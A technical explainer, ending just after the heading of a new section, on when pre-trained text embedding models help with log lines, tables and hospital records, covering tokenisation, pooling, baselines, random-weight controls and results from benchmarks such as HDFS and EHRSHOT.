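# Using Pre-trained Text Embedding Models on Logs, Tables and Other Structured Data: When It Works and When It Fails

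## How a text embedding model turns a record into a vector

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns a passage of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. Passages with similar meanings should get similar lists. This lets a search engine find the documents nearest to a question, or a support desk sort messages by topic, without anyone writing rules for every wording. Developers train these models on natural language, such as books, encyclopaedia articles, web pages, and questions paired with their answers.

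People also use text embedding models on structured data. Here that means log lines, which programs write as they run; event sequences, such as the recorded steps of an insurance claim; table rows; and coded records, such as a hospital file where "E11.9" stands for type 2 diabetes. They write the record out as text (serialisation), pass the text through a pre-trained model, and use the resulting vector in a search index, an alarm or a classifier. Failures can be hard to spot because the model returns a well-formed vector for any string.

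The appeal of text embedding models is clearest for logs. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply pre-trained language models to software logs. Log messages mix free text with identifiers, their formats change with every software update, and labelled examples are scarce. A detector that depends on exact message formats breaks when a developer rewords a message. An embedding model might place "payment failed" near "transaction declined" without any training on either system's logs, and one model can serve many sources. For tables, the hope is to add outside knowledge, as *Embedding World Knowledge into Tabular Models* (Kolomenko, Knauer and Rodner, 2026) describes. An ordinary classifier treats the entries of a "disease type" column as arbitrary categories, whereas a language model has already been trained on text containing those words.

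Embedding models can also cost far less to run than a large language model (LLM) that classifies each record directly. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten LLMs with 26 embedding models on 37 text tasks. The best LLM scored 77.6 and the best embedding model 77.2, a statistical tie, but one pass over the benchmark cost $154 with the LLM and $0.11 with the embedding model. Some systems write millions of log messages a minute (Dietz, Klede and colleagues, *ContraLog*, 2026), and at that volume an LLM is rarely an option.

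### How records differ from prose

The analogy between records and language is older than BERT, the 2018 Google model on which many embedding models build. In *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016) treated a business-process log as a text, the history of one case as a sentence and each event as a word, then trained a network to predict the next event. They noted that the vocabulary of events is far smaller than that of a language, that a case can run much longer than a sentence, and that activities overlap in time, so the order of neighbouring events may be accidental. Event frequencies followed Zipf's law (frequency falls in inverse proportion to rank), as word frequencies do, but the statistical dependence between two events decayed exponentially with the distance between them, whereas in English it decays much more slowly, as a power law.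 Their network learned its event vectors from the event logs themselves, so it relied less on the analogy than today's practice of using vectors learned from prose.

Software logs repeat the same wording over and over with different values. Dietz and colleagues count 11.2 million messages in HDFS, a widely used log from a distributed file system, and a standard parser reduces them to 16 templates (a template is the constant part of a message). Yet 92.4 per cent of the messages are unique as strings, because each carries identifiers and other values. Removing just one kind of identifier reduces the number of distinct messages from 10.3 million to 1.8 million. Sometimes, though, the values are what matters most in a message. For example, two messages that differ only in a voltage reading, 9 V in one and 12 V in the other, can describe a machine in two different states.

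The order of events also affects meaning. "Refund issued" before "payment received" is a problem, but the reverse order is routine.

### One log line, step by step

Take this line:

```
2026-12-05 23:59:58 ERROR payment failed after 3 retries amount=120.50 user=8f3a
```

The record has the usual structure of a log entry, which the thesis *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) describes. Metadata comes first, here a timestamp and a severity level, followed by a message that a developer wrote, part of it fixed and part filled in at run time.

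The model cannot work on characters as they stand, so a tokeniser first cuts the line into units from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 of them, according to Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. Common words get a token of their own and rarer strings fall apart into pieces. The exact cut differs between models, but one that breaks at spaces and punctuation, ignores capitals and then splits the unfamiliar remainder would give roughly this:

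```
2026 - 12 - 05 23 : 59 : 58 error payment failed after 3 retries
amount = 120 . 50 user = 8 f 3 a
```

The tokenizer splits the record into 27 tokens, seven of which are English words. The timestamp takes ten. The user identifier becomes four fragments that mean nothing separately, and the amount becomes three tokens, though models differ in how they split digits.

The number of tokens in a log line depends on where the tokeniser splits it. In the thesis's example, the string "user:johndoe set_new_password:None" is two tokens if the tokeniser splits only at spaces, four if it also splits at colons, and six if it splits at underscores as well. Under the first rule, the payment line would have ten tokens, one of them "amount=120.50", and every new amount would need its own vocabulary entry. Tokenisers fitted to prose avoid that problem by splitting text into smaller pieces, but Dietz and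 colleagues found that they often break log messages into a great many of them. Fitting a tokeniser to a different log does not solve this. One fitted to HDFS needed about 21 tokens for an average HDFS message, while one fitted to a supercomputer's log needed 54 for the same messages.

The model next looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The two equals signs in the payment line get the same starting vector, and BERT adds a second vector for position so that the model can distinguish them. Each layer of the model then replaces every token's vector with a new one that mixes in information from the other tokens, with weights that depend on how the vectors match. This is called attention, and in an embedding model it usually runs in both directions, so "failed" can draw on "payment" to its left and "retries" to its right. After the twelve layers of the smaller BERT, the equals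 sign after "amount" and the one after "user" have different vectors, called contextual vectors because they depend on the surrounding tokens.

The line is still represented by 27 token vectors, and a longer line would have more. Pooling reduces them to one. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared three ways of doing this: averaging all the token vectors, taking the largest value in each dimension, or keeping only the vector of a special marker that BERT puts in front of every input. When the model was trained directly on similarity scores, averaging, which became the default, reached a rank correlation of 87.4 with human judgements (on a scale where 100 is perfect), compared with 86.6 for the marker and 69.9 for the maximum. With another training objective, the three methods came within two points of each other.

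Averaging gives punctuation and digits a large influence on a record's vector. In the payment line, the timestamp supplies ten of the 27 vectors in the average, and "error" supplies one. These shares do not measure influence exactly, because each contextual vector already contains information from other tokens.

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua et al., 2026) describes a model that Google released in 2026, which has 24 layers and represents each token as 512 numbers. If its tokeniser also split the payment line into 27 pieces, the last layer would output 27 × 512 = 13,824 numbers. The model then averages the token vectors into one vector of 512 numbers, converts it to 768 numbers with a learned linear map, and scales the result to length 1. A record of 8,000 tokens would also end up as 768 numbers.

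Vectors of length 1 are convenient because the standard comparison looks only at direction. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

```
cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)
```

Here x · y multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and |x| is the length of x. Suppose embeddings had just two numbers, and one log line had the embedding (3, 4) and another (4, 3). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A third line at (4, −3) would have similarity 0 to the first, since 12 − 12 = 0. A line at (6, 8) would have similarity 1 to the first, because its vector is twice as long but points in the same direction.

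### What training puts into the vector

To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15 per cent of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a mask, and had the network predict the originals from the surrounding text. On the payment line, the task would look like "payment failed after 3 ___", where "retries" is a good guess. If "120" is masked instead, the surrounding text can't determine it, and the network can at best predict plausible digits, so training does little to make it represent amounts precisely. The training text also left out most of Wikipedia's structured data. It consisted of 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, from which Devlin and colleagues had removed the lists, tables and headers.

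Gap-filling also doesn't train the model to compare whole passages. BERT can score whether two sentences match if both are input together, but the number of runs grows with the square of the number of sentences. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware Reimers and Gurevych used. With one vector per sentence, they needed about five seconds.

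To make such vectors usable, they trained BERT further on pairs of sentences. Their main models, trained on about a million labelled pairs, passed both sentences through the same network, then fed the two vectors and the difference between them to a classifier that predicted whether the sentences agreed, contradicted each other or did neither. A second objective, which led to the method most developers use now, uses triplets of an anchor sentence, a matching sentence and a non-matching one. It penalises the network unless the match is closer to the anchor than the non-match by at least a set margin.

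Modern contrastive training replaces the single non-match with many. For a query q, its match p and a set of non-matches n, the core of the loss in EmbeddingGemma 2 is:

```
loss = −log [ e^(cos(q,p)/τ) / ( e^(cos(q,p)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(q,n)/τ) ) ]
```

The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With τ = 0.1, a match at similarity 0.8 and one non-match at 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If the non-match's similarity drops to 0.3, the loss falls below 0.01. Most non-matches come from the other pairs in the same training batch, so they take little extra computation. Developers also add "hard" non-matches that closely resemble the match.

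The vectors therefore depend on which pairs count as matches in training. These are mostly questions with answers, sentences with paraphrases, and searches with the pages or code that satisfy them. Few if any pairs train a model to separate two payment failures with the same wording but amounts of 120.50 and 12,050.00, so any distance between their vectors is a by-product of training on other pairs.

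LLM-based embedding models start from a text generator instead of BERT. A generator is trained to predict the next token, so each token cannot attend to later ones. To build EmbeddingGemma 2, Schechter Vera and colleagues took a Gemma 4 model, let its tokens attend in both directions, and added the averaging, the linear map and the scaling. They then trained the result on about 2.9 trillion tokens, mostly to match the output of a larger embedding model, and used contrastive training in the last stage. Like many recent models, EmbeddingGemma 2 is designed to take a short prefix that names the task, so the same log line gets one vector as a search query and another as a document.

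### The models in use in late 2026

The division into encoder-based and LLM-derived models is standard, and *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) also uses it for multilingual models. The encoder-based models include MiniLM, E5, BGE and the earlier GTE models. The LLM-derived models include Qwen3-Embedding, Google's EmbeddingGemma, NVIDIA's Nemotron, Salesforce's SFR, KaLM and F2LLM. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) notes that many LLM-derived models are built from a Mistral or Qwen model. The sizes below come from Kolomenko and colleagues and from Schechter Vera and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from *LLMs Meet Isolation Kernel* (2026).

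| Model | Kind | Parameters | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | encoder-based | 22 million | 384 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | encoder-based | 109 million | 768 |
| e5-large-v2 | encoder-based | 335 million | 1,024 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (text part) | LLM-based | 271 million | 768 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | LLM-based | 596 million | 1,024 |
| Typical model built on a 7B LLM | LLM-based | about 7 billion | 4,096 |

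The label "LLM-based" describes a model's origin and is a poor guide to its size. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, is smaller than e5-large-v2 when it handles only text. Size also makes little difference to scores on the benchmark that El Assadi and colleagues assembled. A Jina model with 212 million parameters scored 73.9, level with a Salesforce model with 7.1 billion, and the leader, Octen-8B, scored about three points higher. These scores are all for text such as reviews, questions and scientific papers, so they are weak evidence about logs or tables. Practitioners don't seem to give rankings much weight. Kolomenko and colleagues recorded almost 90 million downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model from 2021, in August 2025, about twenty times as many as for any other model in their set of 16.

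### Comparing vectors, or training on them

Once the payment line is a vector, there are two quite different things to do with it.

One way to use the vector is to compare it directly with other vectors. An engineer can search for the past incidents with the highest cosine similarity. Clustering groups lines that lie close together. An anomaly detector can find the closest line from normal operation and use 1 minus the similarity as a score. ContraLog, a detector built by Dietz and colleagues, uses this as one of its scores, though its encoders are trained on the logs themselves. Nearest-neighbour classification also compares vectors directly, because it uses distance to choose which labelled examples to take labels from.

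The other is to train a prediction head, a small model that takes the frozen vector as input. Logistic regression, the usual example, learns one weight per dimension from labelled records and converts the weighted sum of the vector's values into a probability.

The same vectors can be bad for measuring similarity and good for classification. Reimers and Gurevych showed this by comparing BERT, without further training on pairs, with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. They averaged the word or token vectors in both cases. The similarity column below gives the mean rank correlation with human judgements on seven datasets, and the other column gives the mean accuracy of logistic regression on seven classification tasks.

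| Vectors | Cosine similarity | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 61.3 | 81.5 |
| BERT, averaged | 54.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT, start marker only | 29.2 | 84.7 |
| Sentence-BERT (base) | 74.9 | 87.4 |

The start marker is close to useless under cosine similarity, but it beats GloVe with a head on top. Reimers and Gurevych explain that cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, while logistic regression can give some of them more influence. Their training on pairs added 20 points to averaged BERT in the first column and 2.5 in the second, which suggests that it mostly rearranged information that was already there. The two columns come from different tasks, however, so the numbers don't prove this. On the one classification task about paraphrases, averaged BERT scored below GloVe even with a head.

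In a toy embedding with two numbers, the first represents the topic of a log line and the second represents whether the amount is above 100. A large failed payment is at (10, 0.1) and a small one is at (10, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 99.99/100.01, or about 0.9998, so search and clustering treat them as almost the same record. A logistic regression with weight 0 on the first number and 50 on the second can still separate them. It gives the large payment a probability of 0.993 of being large, and the small one 0.007. The vector contains the information about the amount, but that information barely affects distance, because distance adds up the differences over all directions and the difference in this direction is tiny.

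Real embeddings have hundreds of directions, and the vectors tend to vary most along those that reflect topic and wording. Vectors from BERT-style models also tend to point in similar directions, a property known as anisotropy, which makes the differences between them even smaller. A head may therefore read the amount correctly from an embedding even when a search doesn't return payments of similar size.

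In the toy case, the head needed a weight of 50. The usual form of logistic regression penalises large weights, so it may miss a direction in which the vectors vary little unless the inputs are rescaled first. Kolomenko and colleagues rescaled theirs to a common range in every dimension. Most importantly, a head needs labels, which are rare for faults in real logs. Log anomaly detection therefore often relies on distances between vectors, and a value encoded in a vector can have a negligible effect on those distances.

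## Choosing the baselines and controls an embedding must beat

Suppose a prediction head on frozen embeddings picks out failed payments with an AUROC of 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing.) The embedding model may have helped by placing differently worded failures close together. But perhaps every failed payment contains the word "ERROR", and a search for that word would do just as well. We can't distinguish these cases from the score alone, so we need comparisons, the quickest of which take minutes to run.

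### Baselines that need no neural network

Each kind of information in the payment line from the previous section has a standard encoding. Severity is a category, and one-hot encoding gives each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere. If the levels are INFO, WARNING and ERROR, the payment line's ERROR becomes (0, 0, 1). The amount, 120.5, and the number of retries, 3, are already numbers and are usually rescaled to a common range. If the record is a group of events, such as all the log lines for one payment, the baseline is a count of how often each log template occurs. Also counting pairs or triples of neighbouring events keeps some of the order.

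For the words of the message, the usual baseline is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It gives each term in a record a weight:

```
weight = (times the term occurs in the record) × log(N / n)
```

Each occurrence of a term has weight log(N/n), where N is the number of records and n is the number that contain the term. If "payment" occurs in 900 of 1,000 log lines and "failed" in 10, one occurrence of "payment" weighs log(1000/900), or about 0.11, and one of "failed" weighs about 4.6. A term in every line weighs 0. A user identifier that occurs in a single line gets the highest weight, 6.9, so dropping very rare terms first helps. A record's full vector has one entry per term, and singular value decomposition (SVD) can compress it to a few dozen numbers by keeping the directions that account for most of the data.

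TF-IDF cannot place "payment failed" near "transaction declined" because they share no terms. An embedding model should do better on such pairs, but a test set will not reveal this advantage if every message in it repeats wording from the training set.

### How far simple features go on logs

*Benchmarking Self-Supervised Log Embeddings Across Log Modalities and Evaluation Targets* (Zhong, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compared such baselines with learned encoders on four log datasets. One consists of 50,000 simulated rows from an industrial controller, each with categories, a message and measured values. Zhong froze every vector and trained linear models on top. The table gives F1 for sorting rows into triage categories and R² for recovering the measured values. F1 combines precision and recall. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain,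 and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A perfect score is 1 on both.

| Vector | Triage (F1) | Measured values (R²) | Minutes to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot fields | 1.000 | 0.079 | 0.003 |
| TF-IDF of the message | 0.937 | 0.096 | 0.018 |
| All simple features combined | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.053 |
| Learned: small autoencoder | 1.000 | 0.938 | 1.5 |
| Learned: Transformer over fields | 0.937 | 0.440 | 19.5 |

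One-hot fields scored 1.000 on all eight task measures that Zhong reports for this dataset, largely because of how Zhong made the data. The generator assigned anomaly labels by event type, which is one of the columns, so no embedding could have improved on the baseline. Real datasets can have the same flaw less obviously, when someone labelled the records using a rule based on a field that is still in them.

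One-hot fields leave out the measured values, and the R² column shows that the linear model could recover almost nothing of them. Someone who checked only the perfect classification scores would have found no fault with this vector and might have used it to search for rows with similar temperatures.

In HDFS, the file-system log described earlier, each record is the history of one block of stored data, and about 3 per cent of blocks are anomalous. Event counts compressed to 64 numbers reached an F1 of 0.957, compared with 0.968 for the best learned encoder. Event counts ignore the order of events, so order can't matter much for detecting the anomalies in this dataset. Zhong cites a review by Landauer and colleagues, which found that simple techniques can pick up signals in the log datasets that researchers commonly use for anomaly detection.

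The learned encoders did better where the answer depended on a combination of fields or on neighbouring events. In a simulated operational log, the task was to tell from a single row whether the system was moving from one pattern of behaviour to another. The best encoder scored 0.616 and the combined baseline 0.553. Moderate noise widened the gap, with scores of 0.607 and 0.513. With windows of 32 events, however, the simple features did about as well as the encoders on this task, and slightly better on the clean data.

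Zhong trained all of these encoders from scratch on the logs, with no pre-training on natural language, so the thesis can't show whether a model such as MiniLM or Qwen3-Embedding would beat the baselines. It does show how high the baselines can score, and that a vector's score on one target poorly predicts its score on another. Two of the four datasets are synthetic, so the exact numbers matter less than the differences between them.

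### Controls that take the model apart

If an embedding beats the baselines, the next step is to find out which part of the model produced the improvement, because language training is the main reason to expect the result to carry over to new wordings and new systems.

A randomly initialised copy of the embedding model is the most informative control. It keeps the real model's tokeniser, layers and pooling but has random numbers in place of the trained weights. A head may still learn from its vectors, because identical records get identical vectors and records with many tokens in common tend to get similar ones. *No Training Required* (2019) tested untrained sentence encoders on ten standard language tasks. Giving the encoders pre-trained word vectors instead of random ones raised scores by only 5.4 points on average, and by 0.9 points on a paraphrase task.

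Another control looks up each token's starting vector in the model's trained token table and averages these vectors without running the network. The average ignores token order, so "retries=3 limit=5" and "retries=5 limit=3", which contain the same tokens, get exactly the same vector.

The last of the three keeps the same model but removes the field names from the text, so "amount: 120.50, retries: 3" becomes "120.50, 3". If the fields always come in the same order, a head can still identify each value by its position, but the model can no longer use the words "amount" and "retries".

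| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A simple baseline matches the embedding | Fields, counts or words already contain what the task needs, at far lower cost |
| The random copy matches the trained model | The head works from which tokens occur; language training adds nothing measurable |
| The trained model beats the random copy, but the token table matches it | Training produced useful token vectors; order and context don't matter for this task |
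| The trained model beats both | The trained layers contribute something |
| Removing field names lowers the score | The names help, through their meaning or as markers that keep the values apart |
| Removing field names changes nothing | Position is enough, and the meaning of the names plays little part |

*PORTER* (2026), on models of hospital records, uses a stricter variant of the random control. It gives every distinct event description its own random vector of length 1. Identical descriptions still match, but two descriptions that differ by one word are as unrelated as any other two, whereas a random network would leave them similar because of their shared tokens. This tests whether any similarity between descriptions matters, or only their identity. (The next section covers results on health records.)

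The random control sometimes gives a clear result. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) used a classifier to predict, from the embedding of a set of facts, which fact a text generator would leave out. With random weights in the encoder, balanced accuracy fell to 0.49, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so recognising particular words could not explain the original result.

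In other cases, how far a trained encoder beats its random copy depends on the data and the head. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026) reports this control for encoders of recorded movement. With a linear classifier, one trained encoder beat its random copy by 16.2 points on one dataset and 4.3 on another. With a head that takes time into account, the gaps shrank to 13.9 and 2.7. It is therefore best to run the control with the head that will be used in practice.

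A pretrained encoder can also score lower than one with random weights. In *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) found that encoders trained on sequences of unrelated tokens did worse on English than encoders with random weights, probably because the trained encoders had learned to ignore context.

### Embeddings as inputs for predicting numbers

In *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression*, Tang, Yang and Song (2025) ran all three controls on mostly numeric records. They wrote each record as text, embedded it with a version of Google's T5 or Gemini 1.0 models, and averaged the token vectors. They then trained a small network with two hidden layers to predict a number from that average. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on ordinary features (rescaled numbers and one-hot categories). They measured success with Kendall's tau, which is the share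 of pairs that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order.

Their synthetic tasks were 23 mathematical functions from a standard suite for testing optimisation methods. The simplest, Sphere, adds up the squares of its inputs. Tang and colleagues varied the number of inputs up to 100, with 500 data points per task. As the number of inputs grew, predictions from embeddings stayed about as good on most of the functions. Predictions from ordinary features got much worse, both with the small network and with XGBoost, a widely used library for gradient-boosted trees.

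To explain when embeddings do well, Tang and colleagues measured how smoothly the target changes as one moves through the space of vectors. For two records x and x′, the Lipschitz factor is:

```
L(x, x′) = |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖
```

Here f(x) is the number to predict, φ(x) is the vector for the record, and the denominator is the distance between the two vectors. Suppose two compiler settings give running times of 10 and 12 seconds. If their vectors are 0.5 apart, the factor is 4. If the vectors are only 0.01 apart, the factor is 200, and the head needs many examples to learn such a steep change. The factor is large whenever the outcome depends on a value that hardly changes the vector.

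Tang and colleagues rescaled every dimension to the same spread, paired each record with its nearest neighbour, and compared the factors for embeddings with those for ordinary features. The smoother representation tended to give better predictions. Across the 23 functions, the correlation between the gap in smoothness and the gap in accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, depending on the model and the number of inputs. They could do this only for the synthetic functions, because the analysis needs very close pairs of records, which real data may not contain.

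Pre-trained T5 beat both a randomly initialized T5 and the bare token table on the synthetic functions, especially at larger sizes. But both controls also kept their accuracy as the number of inputs grew to 100, so language training can't be what makes embeddings robust to large numbers of inputs.

Tang and colleagues don't identify the cause of this robustness, but averaging the token vectors is a plausible one. Sphere gives all its inputs equal weight, and an average over tokens does roughly the same. When Tang and colleagues used only the last token's vector instead of the average, most of the robustness disappeared. The functions on which embeddings failed to beat both baselines include Linear Slope and Discus, which give their inputs very different weights. However, embeddings also did well on Step Ellipsoidal, whose inputs have unequal weights too, so the explanation doesn't fit every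 result. If it is right, the finding provides little evidence about most tables, where swapping the values of two columns changes what the record means.

The real tasks came from records of engineers at Google tuning learning-rate schedules for image classifiers (Init2Winit), chip designs (L2DA), automated machine learning (AutoML) and compiler settings (XLA). The table gives the percentage of tasks in each family on which embeddings beat ordinary features, with the family's average number of inputs in brackets.

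| Embedding model | Init2Winit (4) | L2DA (10) | AutoML (29) | XLA (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 6.7 | 2.7 | 30.7 | 17.2 |
| T5-XXL | 8.0 | 12.0 | 41.3 | 29.3 |
| Gemini Nano | 11.3 | 9.3 | 29.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0 | 10.7 | 36.0 | 24.1 |

Ordinary features beat embeddings most of the time in every family, even the two with many inputs. Averaged over all tasks, embeddings performed slightly worse.

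Embeddings had their best results on AutoML, but pre-trained T5 was barely better there than randomly initialized T5, so little of the benefit came from language pre-training. On Init2Winit, where the inputs are all numbers, pre-training made a clear difference, but embeddings still lost to plain columns at least four times out of five. Beating the random model by a large margin therefore doesn't justify using an embedding if a few plain columns do better.

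Removing field names made no significant difference to most tasks, but XLA was an exception. This surprised Tang and colleagues because XLA's field names, such as "auto_cross_replica_sharding", are much rarer in ordinary text than "batch_size" or "learning_rate", which occur in the other families.

The choice of head also affected the comparison. XGBoost did better than the small network on ordinary features but consistently worse on T5 embeddings. Using XGBoost alone to test both representations therefore biases the comparison against the embeddings, while using only the small network biases it in their favor. The gap between the two representations narrowed with more training data, so the choice between them matters most when examples are scarce.

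### The claim that language training transfers to other data

It is odd that training on web pages helps T5 with lists of numbers. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, had already claimed more broadly that training on text helps a model with other kinds of data. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, a text generator, which hold nearly all of its weights. They trained only the input and output layers and a few small components on tasks such as recalling bit strings, evaluating nested lists, recognising images and classifying proteins. The frozen model performed about as well as transformers trained in full on each task. When the frozen part had random weights instead, accuracy fell from 98.0 to 91.7 per cent on handwritten digits and from 12.7 to 9.3 per cent on proteins.

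One of the paper's controls suggests that pre-training on language was not essential to this result. A copy of the model pre-trained only to recall random bit strings reached 97.8 per cent on the digits, almost the same as the language model, though it did much worse on proteins.

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks and found that much of the claim depended on the learning rate (the step size in training). Lu and colleagues had used one rate almost throughout, and it was too high for the fully trained models. When Rothermel and colleagues tuned the rate for each model, freezing clearly hurt performance. On nested lists, the frozen language model scored 46.1 per cent, a frozen random one 38.9, and a model trained in full from random weights 57.6. They also found that the original code had cut off long lists and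 dropped every closing bracket, which made some of the problems impossible to solve. Log lines and table rows can lose text in the same way, so it helps to print a few records after tokenisation.

Their results support the narrower claim that language training produces weights that help with other kinds of data, but usually less than training on the data itself does. The frozen language model beat the frozen random one on all four tasks.

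The dispute has since moved to time series, such as electricity use or road traffic. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three forecasting systems built around GPT-2 or LLaMA and removed the language model or replaced it with a single small layer. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, a simplified version beat the original in 26 of 26 comparisons for one system, 22 for another and 19 for the third. For one of the systems, they also compared pretrained weights with random ones. Random weights did as well or better when they then trained the language model on the time series. When they kept it frozen, pretrained weights gave lower errors on seven of eight datasets, but by less than 3 per cent in mean absolute error.

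In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reply that such tests were too small, and train on 55 datasets at once. In their design with a frozen GPT-2, the pre-trained weights beat random weights on all 17 test sets, but the random weights also did worse than no language model on all 17. Comparing only against random weights would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of pre-training, because a frozen random network can scramble the input for the layers after it. The pre-trained model beat the version with no language model on six of ten datasets from familiar sources and six of seven from new ones, and the result on new sources is the best evidence here for language training.

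Other experiments compare training from language weights with training from random initialisation. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) found that T5 models that started from language weights kept their lead over randomly initialised ones to the end of training. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) estimate that a randomly initialised Qwen3 model needs 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same error. Both results concern the starting point for further training, but a frozen embedding model isn't trained further. The forecasting systems also take in numbers through specially trained layers instead of as text, so they are only indirect evidence about text embeddings of records.

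Much of the disagreement comes from comparisons that changed several things at once. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping the data, splits, preprocessing, tuning budget and random seeds the same, and reporting the uncertainty of the paired difference. For embeddings of records, this means fitting TF-IDF vocabularies and scaling on the training records only, tuning a head separately for each representation, and drawing the random copy's weights several times. The uncertainty can be larger than the gain. On Zhong's smallest dataset, 3,117 records from a model factory, the AUROC for predicting failures was 0.815 with the best encoder and 0.763 with event counts, but each figure varied by about 0.06 between seeds.

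## Writing records as text, with health records as the main test

A text embedding model accepts only text, so the user has to decide how to write each record as text. This choice seemed to matter little in the experiments on mostly numeric records, where Tang and colleagues found that dropping the field names rarely made a difference. Health records are a harder test because they consist largely of codes whose characters indicate almost nothing about their meaning, and one patient can have thousands of them.

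### Codes, descriptions and layout

Take a small hospital record with three measurements and a diagnosis. Hospitals often store measurements under LOINC, a coding system for tests and observations, and diagnoses under systems such as ICD-10 or SNOMED. As key-value pairs with the codes left in, the record looks like this:

```
LOINC/718-7=9.1
LOINC/2951-2=131
LOINC/8867-4=118
ICD10/E11.9
```

As a list of descriptions, with a unit and a label for each value, it becomes:

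```
Haemoglobin (g/dL): 9.1 (low)
Sodium (mmol/L): 131 (low)
Heart rate (bpm): 118 (high)
Type 2 diabetes mellitus
```

A tokeniser that split only at spaces and punctuation would cut the first version into 28 tokens and the second into 38. The second contains ten English words and the first contains none. The similarity between two codes is also a misleading guide to whether the entries are alike. LOINC/2028-9 and LOINC/2069-3 look similar, but the first is carbon dioxide and the second is chloride. LOINC/718-7 and SNOMED/271026005 both stand for haemoglobin, though the strings have almost nothing in common. Replacing the codes with descriptions gives both haemoglobin entries a shared word. A large model's training text probably includes common codes such as E11.9, but is much less likely to include a rare or local code.

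Units matter because a number alone can be ambiguous. A haemoglobin of 9.1 is low in grams per decilitre but normal in millimoles per litre, which some European laboratories use. A label such as "low" replaces a comparison between numbers with a word the model has seen in many contexts, but someone has to choose the limits. One format in *Large Language Models are Powerful EHR Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) labels haemoglobin as normal between 12 and 17 g/dL for every patient, although doctors usually apply different limits to men and women.

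The same content can also be written as sentences ("The patient has type 2 diabetes. Her haemoglobin is low, at 9.1 g/dL.") or as Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and list items with symbols. Sentences look most like the training text, but their connecting words are the same in every record, and under average pooling those words contribute to every vector. UCLA Health's *AI model converts hospital records into text for better emergency care decisions* describes a system that writes records as "pseudo-notes". Its method, MEME, embeds each type of data separately, so medications and vital signs, for example, get separate vectors.

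Health records can also be too long to embed in full. The 6,739 patients in EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of hospital records from Stanford, have 41.7 million recorded events, or about 6,200 each. Hegselmann and colleagues could use at most 8,192 tokens per patient, so they had to leave out most events. Their default text is a plain list with one description per line, followed by the value and unit if there are any. It keeps only the latest entry for each code, which removes most of the repetition in a record where four out of five events are laboratory results.

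The vocabularies supplied with the benchmark did not fully cover six of the coding systems. Hegselmann and colleagues added their own mapping files for three, extracted cancer stages from a fourth, and left out the other two because they could not find useful descriptions.

### The EHRSHOT test

EHRSHOT defines 15 prediction tasks in four groups. Three concern hospital operations: whether a stay will last more than a week, whether the patient will return within 30 days, and whether they will need intensive care. Five cover upcoming laboratory results such as anaemia or low sodium, six cover new diagnoses, and one covers the findings of a chest X-ray. Hegselmann and colleagues wrote each patient's record up to the moment of prediction as text, embedded it with a frozen model, and trained logistic regression on the vectors. They averaged the AUROC within each group and then across the four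 groups, so the single X-ray task counts as much as the six diagnosis tasks combined.

The embeddings were compared with two main baselines. One used gradient-boosted trees on counts of how often each medical concept occurs in the record. The other, CLMBR-T-Base, is a 141-million-parameter model trained to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. It had an advantage because its training data came from the same hospital system as the benchmark, though not from the test patients.

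The study has gone through several versions, and they support different conclusions:

| Version | BERT base | Main LLM-based model | Counts, boosted trees | CLMBR-T-Base | LLM-based model + CLMBR-T-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 0.694 | 0.774 (GTE-Qwen2-7B) | 0.719 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| May 2025 | 0.692 | 0.755 (GTE-Qwen2-7B) | 0.719 | 0.769 | 0.786 |
| July 2026 | 0.701 | 0.769 (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.788 |

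A general text model beats the specialised one in the earliest version, loses to it in the May 2025 version, and ties with it in the journal version, where simple counts have the highest score of any single method.

### A leak in the text

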